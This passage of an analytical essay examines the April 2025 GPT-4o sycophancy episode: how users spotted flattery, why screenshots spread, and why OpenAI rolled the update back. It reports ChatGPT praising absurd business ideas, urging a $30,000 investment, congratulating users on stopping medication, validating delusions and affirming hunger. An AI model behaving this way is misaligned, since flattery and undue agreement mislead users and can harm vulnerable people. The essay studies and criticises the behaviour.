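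Another user's advice shows how easily such a comparison goes wrong. The user wrote that if you say you felt unwell after a banana and ask whether bananas are an allergen, ChatGPT will put you off bananas for good, but if you ask about their benefits and drawbacks, you get a balanced answer. The two questions differ in more than tone, because the first reports a symptom, and a good doctor would also answer it differently.

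### The user who remembered an objective April

Some users compared ChatGPT with earlier versions. One recalled that the April release of GPT-4o "maintained objectivity and wasn't sycophantic", and said the model became overly agreeable only in versions after May. But the model's flattery became notorious in April, and OpenAI described that month's update as "noticeably more sycophantic".

The user may have meant the March version, which was in use for most of April, but Altman had also called that one too flattering. Or the user may have missed the April update, which lasted only a few days, or remembered its flattery as coming in a later month. The comment dates from July at the earliest, more than two months after the events. Noshin and colleagues give it as an example of how users track changes between versions, and don't mention that it conflicts with OpenAI's account.

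Users can therefore misremember when the model changed and how it behaved before. Memory is probably most reliable for changes within the last few days, which is what most people complaining on the weekend of 26 April described. Saved conversations would be more reliable, and ChatGPT users usually have them, but rereading a month of old replies takes far more effort than posting a complaint.

### Who is missing from the sample

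The study covers only people who believed they had detected sycophancy and wrote about it. It misses those who took flattery as sound advice, because they had no reason to post about it. The four methods are therefore ones that worked, or seemed to, and the study can't show how often they fail. The researchers also couldn't check the conversations behind the posts, so some users may have mistaken deserved praise for flattery.

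Noshin and colleagues took their keywords from 21 research papers and used software to keep the terms closest in meaning to "sycophancy". The list includes "letter", "press", "upset" and "political", which bring in many unrelated posts, but it omits "glazing", the slang Altman used in April. The researchers acknowledge that their keywords may miss colloquial terms, and that Reddit users are younger, more Western and more technically minded than the public.

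The researchers also estimated how common some themes were by counting words from prepared lists. Serious concerns about sycophancy appeared in about 9.5% of the discussions, and positive feelings about it or related behaviour in about 10%. These figures are rough, but they suggest that many people recognized the behaviour and liked it. The paper gives no such figures for the four detection methods, so it doesn't show which was most common.

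*The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026), a second paper on the same posts, quotes a user who nearly belonged to the missing group. The user had told ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague, and it called the user's feelings "completely justified" and praised their bravery in raising the matter. The user later decided that they had been reading too much into things and that the advice would have escalated an imaginary dispute. Although the reply openly praised the user as well as agreeing too readily, it persuaded them for a time.

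Another user in the same paper asked for help with an email dismissing a colleague. ChatGPT portrayed the colleague as a villain and added a rousing paragraph saying the user was leading everyone into a new future. This user had no quarrel with the colleague and could see that ChatGPT had added the drama. The first user already believed the colleague was at fault, so ChatGPT's agreement may have sounded correct. Two anecdotes are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that people notice undue agreement more easily when they don't share the view it supports.

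### Everyday algorithm auditing

Researchers had studied how ordinary users find faults in software well before ChatGPT existed. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) quotes a definition of an algorithm audit as repeatedly querying a system and using its output to draw conclusions about its hidden workings and possible effects. Experts usually plan these audits. In everyday algorithm auditing, people run into a fault while using the system for their own purposes, then work out together what is wrong.

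*Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) describes step by step the well-known case of Twitter's photo-cropping tool. Users noticed odd crops and suspected that the tool favoured white faces over Black ones. They didn't need access to Twitter's code to test the tool on various images, post evidence for and against the suspicion, and build on one another's results.

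DeVos and colleagues give two main reasons why formal audits miss such faults. Experts may lack the background to know where to look, or the fault may appear only when people use the system in real situations that a tester would struggle to imitate. The second reason fits the April update well. OpenAI tested the model on prepared questions, while users brought it their own half-finished ideas and private quarrels, and often knew much better than any tester what response these deserved.

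Researchers recruited 23 everyday users to see how people find faults. The users first searched Google Images for harmful behaviour while thinking aloud. They then kept a diary for 14 days, recording possible harms in any system they used, and later discussed some of the cases in groups. The diaries produced 160 reports on matters such as gender, race, age and disability. What people looked for and how they interpreted it depended heavily on their own experience of bias, and the group discussions helped greatly.

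The 160 reports show what people can find when they are looking. Participants knew the study's purpose and received $5 per report, up to $30. Most ChatGPT users in April had no such prompting, and the flattery gave them a reason not to look. A biased crop or a refused loan gives people a reason to complain, but flattered users have just been complimented, so the objection may have to come from an onlooker, such as the Reddit user whose friend was in a troubled relationship.

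Discussion can also alert people who would not have noticed alone. ChatGPT's encouragement had made one user in Noshin and colleagues' study certain that a project would succeed. The user lost that confidence when many other people recognized the people-pleasing, and abandoned the project. Learning that the praise was worthless as evidence did not tell the user whether the project was any good.

Faults in ChatGPT are harder for a group to confirm than faults in Twitter's photo-cropping tool. Anyone could upload the same photo to Twitter and check the crop, but ChatGPT's replies vary randomly and depend on each user's memory settings and custom instructions, so other people might not see the same flattery. To convince strangers, a user needed an example in which the flattery was obvious from the prompt and reply alone.

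## Why the screenshots spread

Several users deliberately prompted sycophantic replies. Most of the best-known exchanges from late April began with a joke or a test, and only one, a Reddit post about medication, may have come from someone who meant what they wrote.

### The best-known exchanges

A Reddit user said in a post title that ChatGPT had called their literal "shit on a stick" business idea genius and advised putting $30,000 into it. Willison chose this as his favourite example and quotes the reply at length. ChatGPT praised the user's thinking on production, safety and marketing, singled out a product called "Personalized Piles", and said the user was selling "a feeling", not poop. VentureBeat's later article, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*, describes the business as a gag. ChatGPT had also called it a gag gift, and some enthusiasm was defensible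 because novelty gifts can make money. The advice to invest $30,000 is much harder to defend, because someone who followed it could lose the money.

Another user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. That reply is far milder than "genius", and a polite friend might give it too. The exchange is funny because everyone knows that people don't want soggy cereal.

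Josh Whiton, who describes himself as an AI philosopher, tested the model by asking about his IQ in misspelled, ungrammatical English. VentureBeat reproduces the answer, which estimated his IQ at 130 to 145 and added that comparing him to most people "almost insults" the quality of his mind. A few misspelled lines are no reason to assume an exceptional score, though they don't prove low intelligence either. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of people score above 130. If ChatGPT gave this estimate to a representative sample of the population, it would be wrong about nearly all of them.

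The toaster came from a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills some victims and spares others. A user claimed to have saved a toaster and sacrificed three cows and two cats. ChatGPT answered that this was not "wrong" and that the user had prioritized what mattered most to them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the query make-believe. Unlike the business and IQ replies, this one agrees unduly with the user but hardly praises them. It spread anyway because the choice was plainly absurd.

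At least two exchanges about medication circulated, and they are easy to confuse. On X, @AISafetyMemes posted what VentureBeat calls an example prompt, written as someone who had stopped taking medication, left their family, and blamed the family for radio signals coming through the walls. ChatGPT congratulated the writer on taking control of their life and said it was proud of them. VentureBeat's later article says the user was pretending.

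In the other exchange, which was posted on Reddit, a user told ChatGPT that he was going to stop taking his medication. It replied, "I am so proud of you, and I honor your journey," according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025). The article doesn't indicate whether he was serious. People sometimes have good medical reasons to stop taking a drug, so this exchange is less clear-cut than the one with the radio signals.

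Some less famous examples look more like ordinary use. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* mentions a user who told ChatGPT that a vase they were discussing reminded him of a photo by the Czech photographer Josef Sudek. ChatGPT called him "an absolute bloodhound of beauty". When another user complained that the model had become too sycophantic, it praised the complaint as a sign of unusual self-awareness.

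### What made them easy to pass on

In the invented quarrel, a woman plans to skip her sister's wedding over a forgotten birthday. If ChatGPT had calmly approved that plan for a real user in April, a screenshot of the reply would probably not have spread.

Readers can see the problem in each of the famous exchanges from a single prompt and reply. One reply can't show a general tendency, but it can show a fault if the prompt makes that reply hard to defend. It is almost never sensible to congratulate someone on stopping medication because of radio signals in the walls. But the reply about the wedding might be reasonable if the birthday was the latest of many slights. To show that ChatGPT agreed too readily, the woman would need to collect its replies to several quarrels, including some in which the user was clearly at fault.

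Long conversations are harder to pass on than short ones, even when the accusation is more serious. The X account @IndieQuickTake posted several screenshots of a conversation that ended, in the poster's words, in "an open endorsement for engaging in terrorism". VentureBeat reported this description without reproducing the conversation, and Georgetown Law later wrote that ChatGPT had "allegedly" supported such plans. Readers of these summaries had to rely on the poster's judgement instead of judging for themselves, as they could with the IQ estimate.

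A stranger also needs no expertise to judge the famous examples. The misspellings are visible in Whiton's question, and anyone can object to the toaster without studying animal ethics. But in the quarrel, a stranger lacks the most important facts, because the screenshot shows only what the woman chose to tell ChatGPT about her sister. Her sister might spot the problem at once, but she is unlikely to see the conversation.

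Doubtful readers with access to the April update could try the joke prompts themselves. The post about the stick business, for example, linked to its prompt. A thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Asking GPT-4o to judge increasingly terrible business ideas*, describes a test in which Matt Shumer offered GPT-4o worse and worse ideas until it objected. The person who started the thread thought it had taken four tries. This kind of test is a little more informative than a single screenshot because it roughly shows how bad an idea has to be before the model objects.

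A stranger could also paste in the message about the wedding and might well get a similar reply, but they couldn't tell whether the agreement was undue without knowing what had happened between the sisters. The woman also has a reason to keep the original private, because posting it would expose a family dispute, while a post about an imaginary toaster exposes nothing private.

The examples were also funny or alarming, and some evidence suggests that this helps things spread. *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (Berger and Milkman, 2012) tracked 6,956 articles from the New York Times home page over three months in 2008 and recorded which ones made the newspaper's most e-mailed list. An article that evoked one standard deviation more anger than average was about 34% more likely to make the list. The same increase in sadness made an article 16% less likely to make it. Berger and Milkman argue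 that people share more when an emotion stirs them up, whether it is pleasant or unpleasant.

They also tested amusement and anger in two small experiments. In one, 49 people read that a sausage brand had hired either a farmer or a rabbi as its spokesperson. Their stated willingness to share the story averaged 2.92 on a seven-point scale for the farmer version and 3.97 for the rabbi version. In the other, 45 people read either a milder or a more infuriating account of an airline damaging a band's guitars. Willingness to share averaged 3.37 for the milder account and 5.71 for the more infuriating one.

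The toaster and stick business screenshots plausibly spread because they amused people, and the medication replies because they made people angry or anxious. The evidence fits only loosely, since forwarding a newspaper article to a relative in 2008 differs from reposting a screenshot on X, and the experiments measured what people said they would do. A calm reply about a family wedding would probably provoke little amusement, anger or anxiety. Someone who knew the sisters might find it sad, and sadness made sharing less likely in Berger and Milkman's data.

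People also had a ready word for the behaviour, "glazing", which was short, rude and worked as a comment under any screenshot. Altman used it, and McLaughlin, the model designer at OpenAI, wrote of "4o's glazing/sycophancy". But the word probably mattered less than the examples. SiliconANGLE reports that Reddit users had been complaining of a "praise bias" since the start of the year. That name was usable too, but the complaints didn't set off a comparable outcry. The model may have flattered less at the time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word. People also had a familiar name for undue agreement, calling ChatGPT a "yes-man", so the reply about the wedding meets this condition but not most of the others.

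One complaint about a private relationship did spread. In the Reddit post described earlier, a user said ChatGPT was telling a friend that the couple should break up. VentureBeat quoted the post, and the head of the AI company Hugging Face reposted a screenshot of it. But the screenshot showed the user's complaint, not the friend's conversation with ChatGPT. In the title, the user also accused OpenAI of "psychologically manipulating" its users, and strangers could repeat that accusation without being able to judge whether the couple should have stayed together.

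### Flattered users and onlookers

A compliment that one person received in private looks different to the thousands who see it in a screenshot. Psychologists have studied this difference in research on ingratiation, which is behaviour intended to make someone like you. Vonk writes in the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* that observers tend to notice it quickly, while its targets are less suspicious. Most people think well of themselves, so they have little motive to examine flattery that agrees with them.

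*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) combined the results of earlier studies. Ingratiation slightly improved people's evaluations of the ingratiator's performance and had a significantly larger positive effect on how much they liked the ingratiator. The effects varied with several conditions, including whether the person judging was the target or an observer and how transparent the ingratiation seemed.

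Vonk's own experiments, published in 2002, suggest that flattery can work on people who don't believe it. College students generally liked people who complimented them, whether or not they thought the compliments were true, according to ISHN's *Flattery may get you somewhere with employees*. In a separate experiment, described in *Sincere praise and flattery*, an on-screen face gave participants feedback. They recognized the flattery, and it made them less happy than sincere praise did, but they were still happier than participants in the control condition. A ChatGPT user could likewise see that "genius" was an exaggeration and still be pleased to read it.

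None of this research tested how people react to screenshots of a chatbot, so applying it to April 2025 is an inference. Older experiments with computers offer some support. *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson* describes work by Reeves and Nass, who found that people liked a computer more when it flattered them than when it gave no feedback. Johnson and colleagues later found that only people with a lot of computer experience responded to a computer's flattery much as they would to a person's. This is a reason not to assume that technically minded users were immune to flattery.

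The comparison with people is weaker on motives. Onlookers usually recognize a junior employee's flattery of the boss because they know what the employee stands to gain. ChatGPT gains nothing personally from complimenting a user. Some onlookers in April suspected the company instead, as the accusation of psychological manipulation shows. Others recognized the flattery without considering motives, because they could see that the business idea was terrible.

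Onlookers don't always react badly to flattery. In *Captatio Benevolentiae*, Cavazza and Guidetti had Italian students read a speech by a fictitious candidate who said he had always valued the students of the department he was visiting. In the first experiment, with 63 participants, students from the flattered department rated him higher than a control group did. Onlookers from other departments gave him ratings in between, which did not differ significantly from either group's. A second experiment compared praise for students with praise for farmers. From both experiments, Cavazza and Guidetti concluded that flattery also improved the candidate's standing with onlookers.

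The candidate's compliment was a single, fairly ordinary sentence. It is much easier to reject a compliment like "You come across as unusually sharp" in reply to a misspelled question. An onlooker's advantage may therefore depend on how excessive the praise is, and a screenshot of mild praise for a decent idea might have made ChatGPT look friendly.

Envy could also make onlookers hostile. HKUST (2016) summarizes four experiments on people who watched a salesperson flatter another customer's dress sense. The researchers argued that watchers compare themselves with the flattered customer and react badly at first, even if the compliment seems sincere. Envy probably explains little of the reaction to ChatGPT, because anyone who felt left out could get a compliment from the app too, and the compliments were worth less once people discovered that everyone was getting them.

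Flattered people also risk looking foolish in public. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) reports seven studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants in total, on leaders who do favours for people who flatter them. Observers often concluded that such leaders had naively fallen for the flattery, and thought them less competent. ChatGPT users are in a different position, but the result may help explain why so many posts were mocking. Proudly posting "ChatGPT says my idea is genius" may make a user look naive, while posting the same reply as a joke shows that they have seen through it. A user who believed the praise and feared ridicule had good reason not to post.

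The famous screenshots came largely from people who had written joke prompts and were unusually well placed to notice the flattery because they had no stake in the answers. Whiton, for example, received the IQ estimate in reply to a question he had written as a test, so he didn't need it to be true. A sincere user with a real business plan would have hoped to hear that it was brilliant, and the screenshots provide little evidence of how that user would have reacted to the same words.

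### What a screenshot can establish

Anyone can fake a screenshot by editing the image or by changing the text on a web page before capturing it. The press reported some examples cautiously, either for this reason or because it had them second-hand. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) took the toaster example from Mashable and the medication reply from the BBC, and reported that ChatGPT "appeared to" give these answers. Any single image could therefore be fake, but fakes can't explain the whole episode, because OpenAI confirmed that the update was overly flattering.

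Retelling can distort even an authentic exchange. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* quotes a reply in which ChatGPT described the toaster choice, after the fact, as reflecting the user's priorities. In SiliconANGLE's version, ChatGPT told the user that he should have done what mattered most to him, which sounds more like advice. Live Science's introduction mentions users who "said they'd harmed animals", which is accurate but could leave readers thinking that someone really had. The $30,000 figure for the stick business comes from the Reddit post's title and doesn't appear in the passage that Willison quotes.

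A real screenshot may also leave out the text that produced the reply. The user could have cropped out an earlier message, such as a request to play an overexcited investor, or set custom instructions asking for constant encouragement. In one case, the reported exchange included the request. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that a user feigned an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. That reply was dangerous, but it is more an example of a model complying with a harmful request than of one giving unprompted praise.

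Some of the hidden text came from OpenAI's system prompt. If that prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe", the joke prompts may have drawn out more flattery than a plainly written business plan would have, though this would not make the advice about $30,000 any better. Willison chose to believe that OpenAI had removed the "vibe" instruction as part of its fix, since the company hadn't denied it.

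An authentic screenshot that includes everything that shaped the reply proves that the model can respond that way. For the medication reply, that alone is serious, because a company would want such an answer to be extremely rare. But the screenshot doesn't show how rare it is. Suppose 1,000 people try absurd business ideas and the model praises only 1% of them. About ten people will get a ridiculous reply, and the chance that nobody does is less than one in 10,000. If the model praises 60% of the ideas, about 600 people will get one. In either case, the public would see the funniest few, and those might look the same.

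Repeating a prompt gives better evidence, if people also report the dull results. Suppose five people agree in advance to try the stick prompt once each and publish whatever they get. If all five get replies that call the idea genius, we can rule out a 1% rate, because the chance of that result would be one in ten billion. Even at a 50% rate, it would happen only about 3% of the time. The test would show that the April update usually flattered this idea, but not how the model treated other ideas or people who were serious about theirs.

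A screenshot also can't show that an update caused the behaviour. About two weeks after the rollback, the musician Giorgio Momurder pretended to be having a paranoid breakdown and told ChatGPT about tormenting relatives and coded messages in pop songs. According to Wilkins in *AI Brown-Nosing Is Becoming a Huge Problem for Society*, ChatGPT replied that this was real and the musician was not delusional. The exchange closely resembles the one about the radio signals, but it came from a later version of ChatGPT. To attribute the earlier reply to the April update, someone would have had to run the same prompt many times on the March version as well.

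What people share depends partly on what they expect. Berger and Milkman found that surprising articles were more likely to reach the most e-mailed list, and in April people were surprised that ChatGPT would praise anything. Later in 2025, a user told ChatGPT about quitting a job to pursue a terrible business idea, and it advised against the plan. Tangermann reports in *What Happens If You Tell ChatGPT You’re Quitting Your Job* that the user's post about the exchange also went viral. By then, many people expected flattery, so they found ChatGPT's disagreement surprising enough to share.

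## Why OpenAI reversed the update within days

OpenAI released the April update because the people in its A/B test liked it. The company has published no later figures that contradict that result. By Sunday it had received many public objections, mostly from people Hill and Valentino-DeVries call its "most vocal users", and it reversed the update anyway.

### Who complained, and who was listening

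Senior people at OpenAI read and posted on X, so annoyed users could reach them there without going through customer support. Altman conceded the problem there on Friday, and McLaughlin, the model designer, announced the first fix on Monday.

Most of the complaints came from keen users on X and Reddit, but a few came from people who were hard for OpenAI to ignore. VentureBeat quotes two of them. Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI, wrote on Sunday night that developers were dangerously making models into people pleasers "at all costs". Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, shared the Reddit post about the friend's relationship and added, "We don't talk enough about manipulation risks of AI!" His concern isn't wrong just because he had a commercial interest in the message, but his company hosts openly available models, and the post's title urged people to run AI on their own machines.

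Shear and Delangue also shifted the complaint from the model's tone to its danger. A company can treat an irritating tone as a matter of taste and wait for people to get used to it, but waiting is harder when a former chief executive calls the behaviour dangerous.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which posts influenced the decision to reverse the update. VentureBeat presents Altman's late-Sunday admission as a response to the outcry, but Shear posted the same night, and the article doesn't give the times, so readers can't tell which came first. OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up" without naming anyone.

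Journalists probably influenced OpenAI's public explanation more than its decision to reverse the update. BGR and VentureBeat published their stories on Monday, and by Wednesday several reporters had contacted Willison about the problem. He found it more notable that OpenAI had posted a statement on its news site than what the statement said. CNN (2025) reported that OpenAI withdrew the update "after users shared screenshots and anecdotes", which gives the order of events but doesn't prove that the users' posts caused the withdrawal.

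Earlier emails from happy users had less effect. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of messages from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said they put the new behaviour "on our radar". Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't mention any update that OpenAI withdrew as a result. The people who wrote these emails were not complaining, though some may have been at greater risk than the user who joked about a soggy cereal cafe.

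### A new instruction, then the old model

OpenAI first tried to fix the problem by editing the system prompt on the night of 27 April. This was quick because it did not change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Outsiders know the wording only from the prompts that Pliny the Liberator extracted. Willison (2025) compares the two and shows that the new text dropped the "vibe" instruction and told the model to be direct and to "engage warmly yet honestly".

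Willison later added that OpenAI had confirmed the "vibe" instruction was not the cause, and that other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer. OpenAI described the edit as a temporary workaround. McLaughlin had blamed a system message with unintended effects, but these accounts do not explain which part of it he meant.

An instruction might not have been enough. Users complained that weekend that the model ignored their custom instructions, so it might have ignored OpenAI's as well. McLaughlin claimed only that GPT-4o should be "slightly better". Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, told Reddit users after the rollback that system prompts were too blunt a tool for something as delicate as disagreeing gracefully. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI was relying more on changes to training.

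The second remedy, the full rollback, restored the March version's weights. It was more reliable than the prompt edit, but it also removed the update's improvements to memory, science and coding, because OpenAI couldn't separate them from the flattery. The prompt edit would have preserved those improvements. OpenAI gave them up a day after making the edit, which showed that it didn't expect the edit to solve the problem.

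### What made it cheap to go back

ChatGPT runs on servers that OpenAI controls, so the company could replace the model for everyone without asking users to install anything. If OpenAI had published the weights for download, people could have kept using their copies. VentureBeat advised businesses to consider running open models themselves so that no supplier could change a model overnight, though this would also prevent a supplier from fixing a faulty model that quickly.

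OpenAI also had a replacement ready. The March version had served the same users until a few days earlier, so the company knew it worked at that scale. Going back further would have lost that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding, which OpenAI wanted to keep.

The Model Spec already ruled out sycophancy, and users could point to the rule, so nobody had to argue at length about whether the behaviour was a fault. Lambert considers this a major benefit of publishing such a document, because outsiders can tell a failure to meet the company's aims from a deliberate choice. If the update had instead made ChatGPT slightly less willing to raise objections nobody had asked for, some people would have called that a fault and others good manners, and OpenAI would have had to settle the question before deciding whether to reverse the update.

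Finally, the complaints confirmed the Model Behavior team's warning from before the release. Because the team and users had reached the same conclusion separately, it was harder for managers to dismiss the posts as the usual grumbling after any change.

OpenAI's leaders have since described easy reversal as part of how they work. In *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI*, a podcast episode released on 1 July (OpenAI, 2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, compared early model releases to hardware, which a company ships rarely and has to get right. He said updates had become more like software, which a company can withdraw if something doesn't work. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said there was no substitute for fast public feedback.

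This approach is appealing when prepared tests miss problems, as they did in April. But it makes users part of the testing, and it protects them only from faults that somebody notices and reports. A rollback also can't undo what people did in the meantime. For example, it wouldn't restore the job of someone who quit because ChatGPT called the plan brave.

### Did the mockery force the decision?

OpenAI mainly credits its own monitoring for the reversal. It wrote that it spent the two days after the rollout watching "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", and that by Sunday the model was clearly not meeting expectations. By this account, the company was already looking for problems, found them and acted, and would have done so even if nobody had posted jokes about the model.

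According to Lambert, some people in AI thought the flattery was deliberate and believed that OpenAI reversed it only because of the reaction. Even if the flattery was an honest mistake, OpenAI could still have needed public ridicule to correct it.

These readings are hard to choose between mainly because "user feedback" is ambiguous. It could mean thumbs ratings, messages to customer support, posts on X or all of these. If it includes the posts, the monitoring partly consisted of reading the mockery, and the two readings are nearly the same.

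If it means only private data, it is hard to see what would have alarmed the company so soon. Such data had favoured the update in the A/B test. By Sunday night, the update had reached even its first users less than four days earlier, so OpenAI couldn't yet have known whether they would return the following week. Thumbs-down ratings might have risen, but OpenAI hasn't said they did.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of psychological distress, the kind of harm sycophancy can do. OpenAI was still preparing its tests for sycophancy. Of the private signals, staff misgivings were the most likely to reveal the problem, but OpenAI had already overruled them once.

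Chen's account on the podcast also credits outsiders, although he meant to praise the company. He said that "a small fraction of our power users" had flagged the behaviour, that most users hadn't noticed it, and that OpenAI had picked the problem up early. One in a thousand ChatGPT users would be 500,000 people, enough to fill X with complaints for a weekend but too few to change an average across all users by much.

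Chen didn't say how he knew that most people hadn't noticed. If he inferred it from the number of complaints, he counted people who noticed but didn't complain as not having noticed. The non-technical sister who found ChatGPT hard to trust would have been one of them if her sibling hadn't posted about her on X.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI had decided by Sunday to go back to the March version. Altman's post late that night promised only "fixes", some that day and some during the week, and McLaughlin's post on Monday said GPT-4o would "continue to improve" over the week. Neither mentioned a rollback, which Altman later said had begun on Monday night. During Monday, press coverage grew and OpenAI's teams met in an improvised war room. Turley remembered thinking that day, "We need to solve it frickin' quickly." Altman and McLaughlin may have been keeping quiet about a decision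 already made, or OpenAI may have first hoped that the prompt edit would be enough and changed its mind as Monday went on.

The March version, which Altman later also called too flattering, was in use for about four weeks while OpenAI monitored the same kinds of data. Some users complained, but there was no widespread mockery, and OpenAI didn't reverse the update. This suggests that OpenAI would have been slow to act on monitoring alone. The comparison is rough, because milder flattery would produce weaker signals, both private and public.

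The outcry probably explains why OpenAI acted so quickly. The company had sceptical staff and was preparing a sycophancy test, so it might well have found the fault itself within weeks or months. But little of what it has described would have led it to withdraw a popular update by Monday. Daily figures for thumbs-down ratings, or the messages in which managers made the decision, could show otherwise, but OpenAI has published neither.

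### What OpenAI promised

In its explanation of 2 May, OpenAI made several commitments about future releases:

- Faults of behaviour, such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and a bad personality, would be able to block a release. This would apply even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' judgement, and even if the A/B test looked good.
- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the release process, and OpenAI would improve its tests of whether models follow the Model Spec.
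- Hands-on checks would count for more in the final decision.
- In some cases, users could volunteer to try a model in an "alpha" phase before its release.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

Three days earlier, OpenAI had also promised users a choice of default personalities and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using their feedback. It did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward signal.

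The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the explanation but thought OpenAI had drawn too narrow a lesson. He argued that the company would now test for sycophancy because it had been embarrassed by it, but that the next fault would probably be something else. He wanted OpenAI to think systematically about what else could go wrong and to write a test for every rule in the Model Spec that a model might break. He also wanted hands-on testers to be able to veto a release unless they were persuaded to drop their objections, and accepted that OpenAI's first commitment came close to giving them that power.

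OpenAI had partly anticipated the complaint about narrow testing. Its first statement promised more evaluations to find "issues beyond sycophancy", and its second promised better coverage of the Model Spec. But these were general aims. Mowshowitz was right that OpenAI had made a firm commitment only on the fault already identified, sycophancy, by adding tests for it to the release process.

Even a test for sycophancy could be too narrow. Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, agreed that the company should have tested for it, but asked what such tests would have shown. If OpenAI had based a test on the April screenshots, it might have given the model 100 absurd business ideas and counted how often it called them genius. A model that calmly explained how to register the soggy cereal company, and treated the other ideas the same way, would have gotten a perfect score even if it never warned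 users that the ideas were bad.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with dangers from advanced AI, wrote on X that people were talking about sycophancy only because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". He expected later systems to flatter more skilfully. If he is right, a release process that relies on complaints will get worse at catching sycophancy as models improve, unless the tests improve too.

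### Signs that OpenAI kept its word

OpenAI did keep some of its promises. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, the company announced that it was making the new model "warmer and friendlier", in a notice quoted in the OpenAI community forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. OpenAI called the changes subtle, gave "Good question" and "Great start" as examples, and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with the previous GPT-5 personality. This was an improvement on April, when it had said nothing about praise and had no test for sycophancy.

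Users still had to take much of the notice on trust. As quoted, it gives no figures, doesn't explain what the test counted and lists no known limitations. OpenAI said the new phrases were "not flattery", but whether "Great start" is flattery depends on the quality of the work being praised. The person who started the thread was already complaining that "Great question!" had begun to appear in replies.

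OpenAI also delivered the choice of personalities. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by late November customers could pick options such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". After GPT-5's release, the company also analysed a sample of conversations for signs of psychosis, mania and emotional attachment, which it had not been doing in April. That analysis could reveal harm that users don't report, but it doesn't measure how readily the model agrees with them.

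The promise to block releases is the hardest to check from outside. The public may never learn that staff objected to a model if OpenAI quietly retrains it, and can't tell from a release whether anyone objected. The pressure to override such objections continued. In October, Turley told employees that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

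## The milder flattery that the rollback restored

The March version of GPT-4o is the nearest thing to a test of whether people notice milder flattery. OpenAI released it on 27 March 2025, replaced it with the April update about four weeks later, and brought it back within days. Altman counted it among the updates that had made the model too sycophantic, and OpenAI described the April update as "noticeably more sycophantic". The March version therefore also flattered people, but less than the April update did.

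### Which version came back

Accounts differ on which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names the November 2024 model, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, but gives no source. If that were right, the rollback would have removed both of the updates Altman seemed to be criticizing, and the March version would not have been restored.

OpenAI's records suggest that the rollback restored the March version of GPT-4o. Its release notes list updates to the model on 20 November 2024 and on 29 January, 27 March and 25 April 2025. On 29 April the company wrote that it had "reverted the most recent update", which would leave the March version in place. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed employees, also name the late-March version, whose gains in mathematics, science and coding OpenAI wanted to keep. A return to the November version would also have undone the January update, which had extended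 the model's training data from November 2023 to June 2024, and OpenAI mentioned no such loss.

OpenAI's model names may explain the discrepancy. The company offered the March version to developers as "chatgpt-4o-latest" and said a model with a date in its name would follow in the coming weeks. Someone looking for the newest dated model before the April update could easily have chosen the November one. This explanation is a guess, but the evidence for the March version is much stronger.

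### The first four weeks

When OpenAI released the March version, it told users that GPT-4o now felt "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative". It said early testers thought the model better understood what they meant. It also promised slightly more concise replies with fewer emojis, but didn't mention praise.

Some users noticed the flattery anyway. In a post on 18 April, the software engineer Craig Weiss called ChatGPT "suddenly the biggest suckup" and said it "literally will validate everything I say", according to Entrepreneur. By 22 April the technology site Ars Technica had reported on the complaints. That day, *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) described Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes in which people found the model relentlessly chipper and complained that it did not push back even on their worst ideas. At least some of them had therefore noticed undue agreement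 as well as praise.

The upvotes show that many people recognized the complaint, but some of them may not have noticed the flattery until they read the thread. Alberto Romero, who writes a newsletter about AI, admits in *ChatGPT's Excessive Sycophancy Has Set Off Everyone's Alarm Bells* (Romero, 2025) that he started noticing it only after users "who know how to spot this stuff" had pointed it out, among them an anonymous X account called Near. If someone who wrote about AI for a living needed others to point it out, many ordinary users probably did too.

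The complaints about the March update also came late, whereas users complained about the April update right away. Weiss posted 22 days after the March update, so his word "suddenly" is puzzling. He may have been using ChatGPT less before then, or for other things. OpenAI may also have changed something in mid-April, such as the system prompt. Its release notes list no change to GPT-4o between 27 March and 25 April, but OpenAI later admitted that its notes on the April update had not included enough information about the changes.

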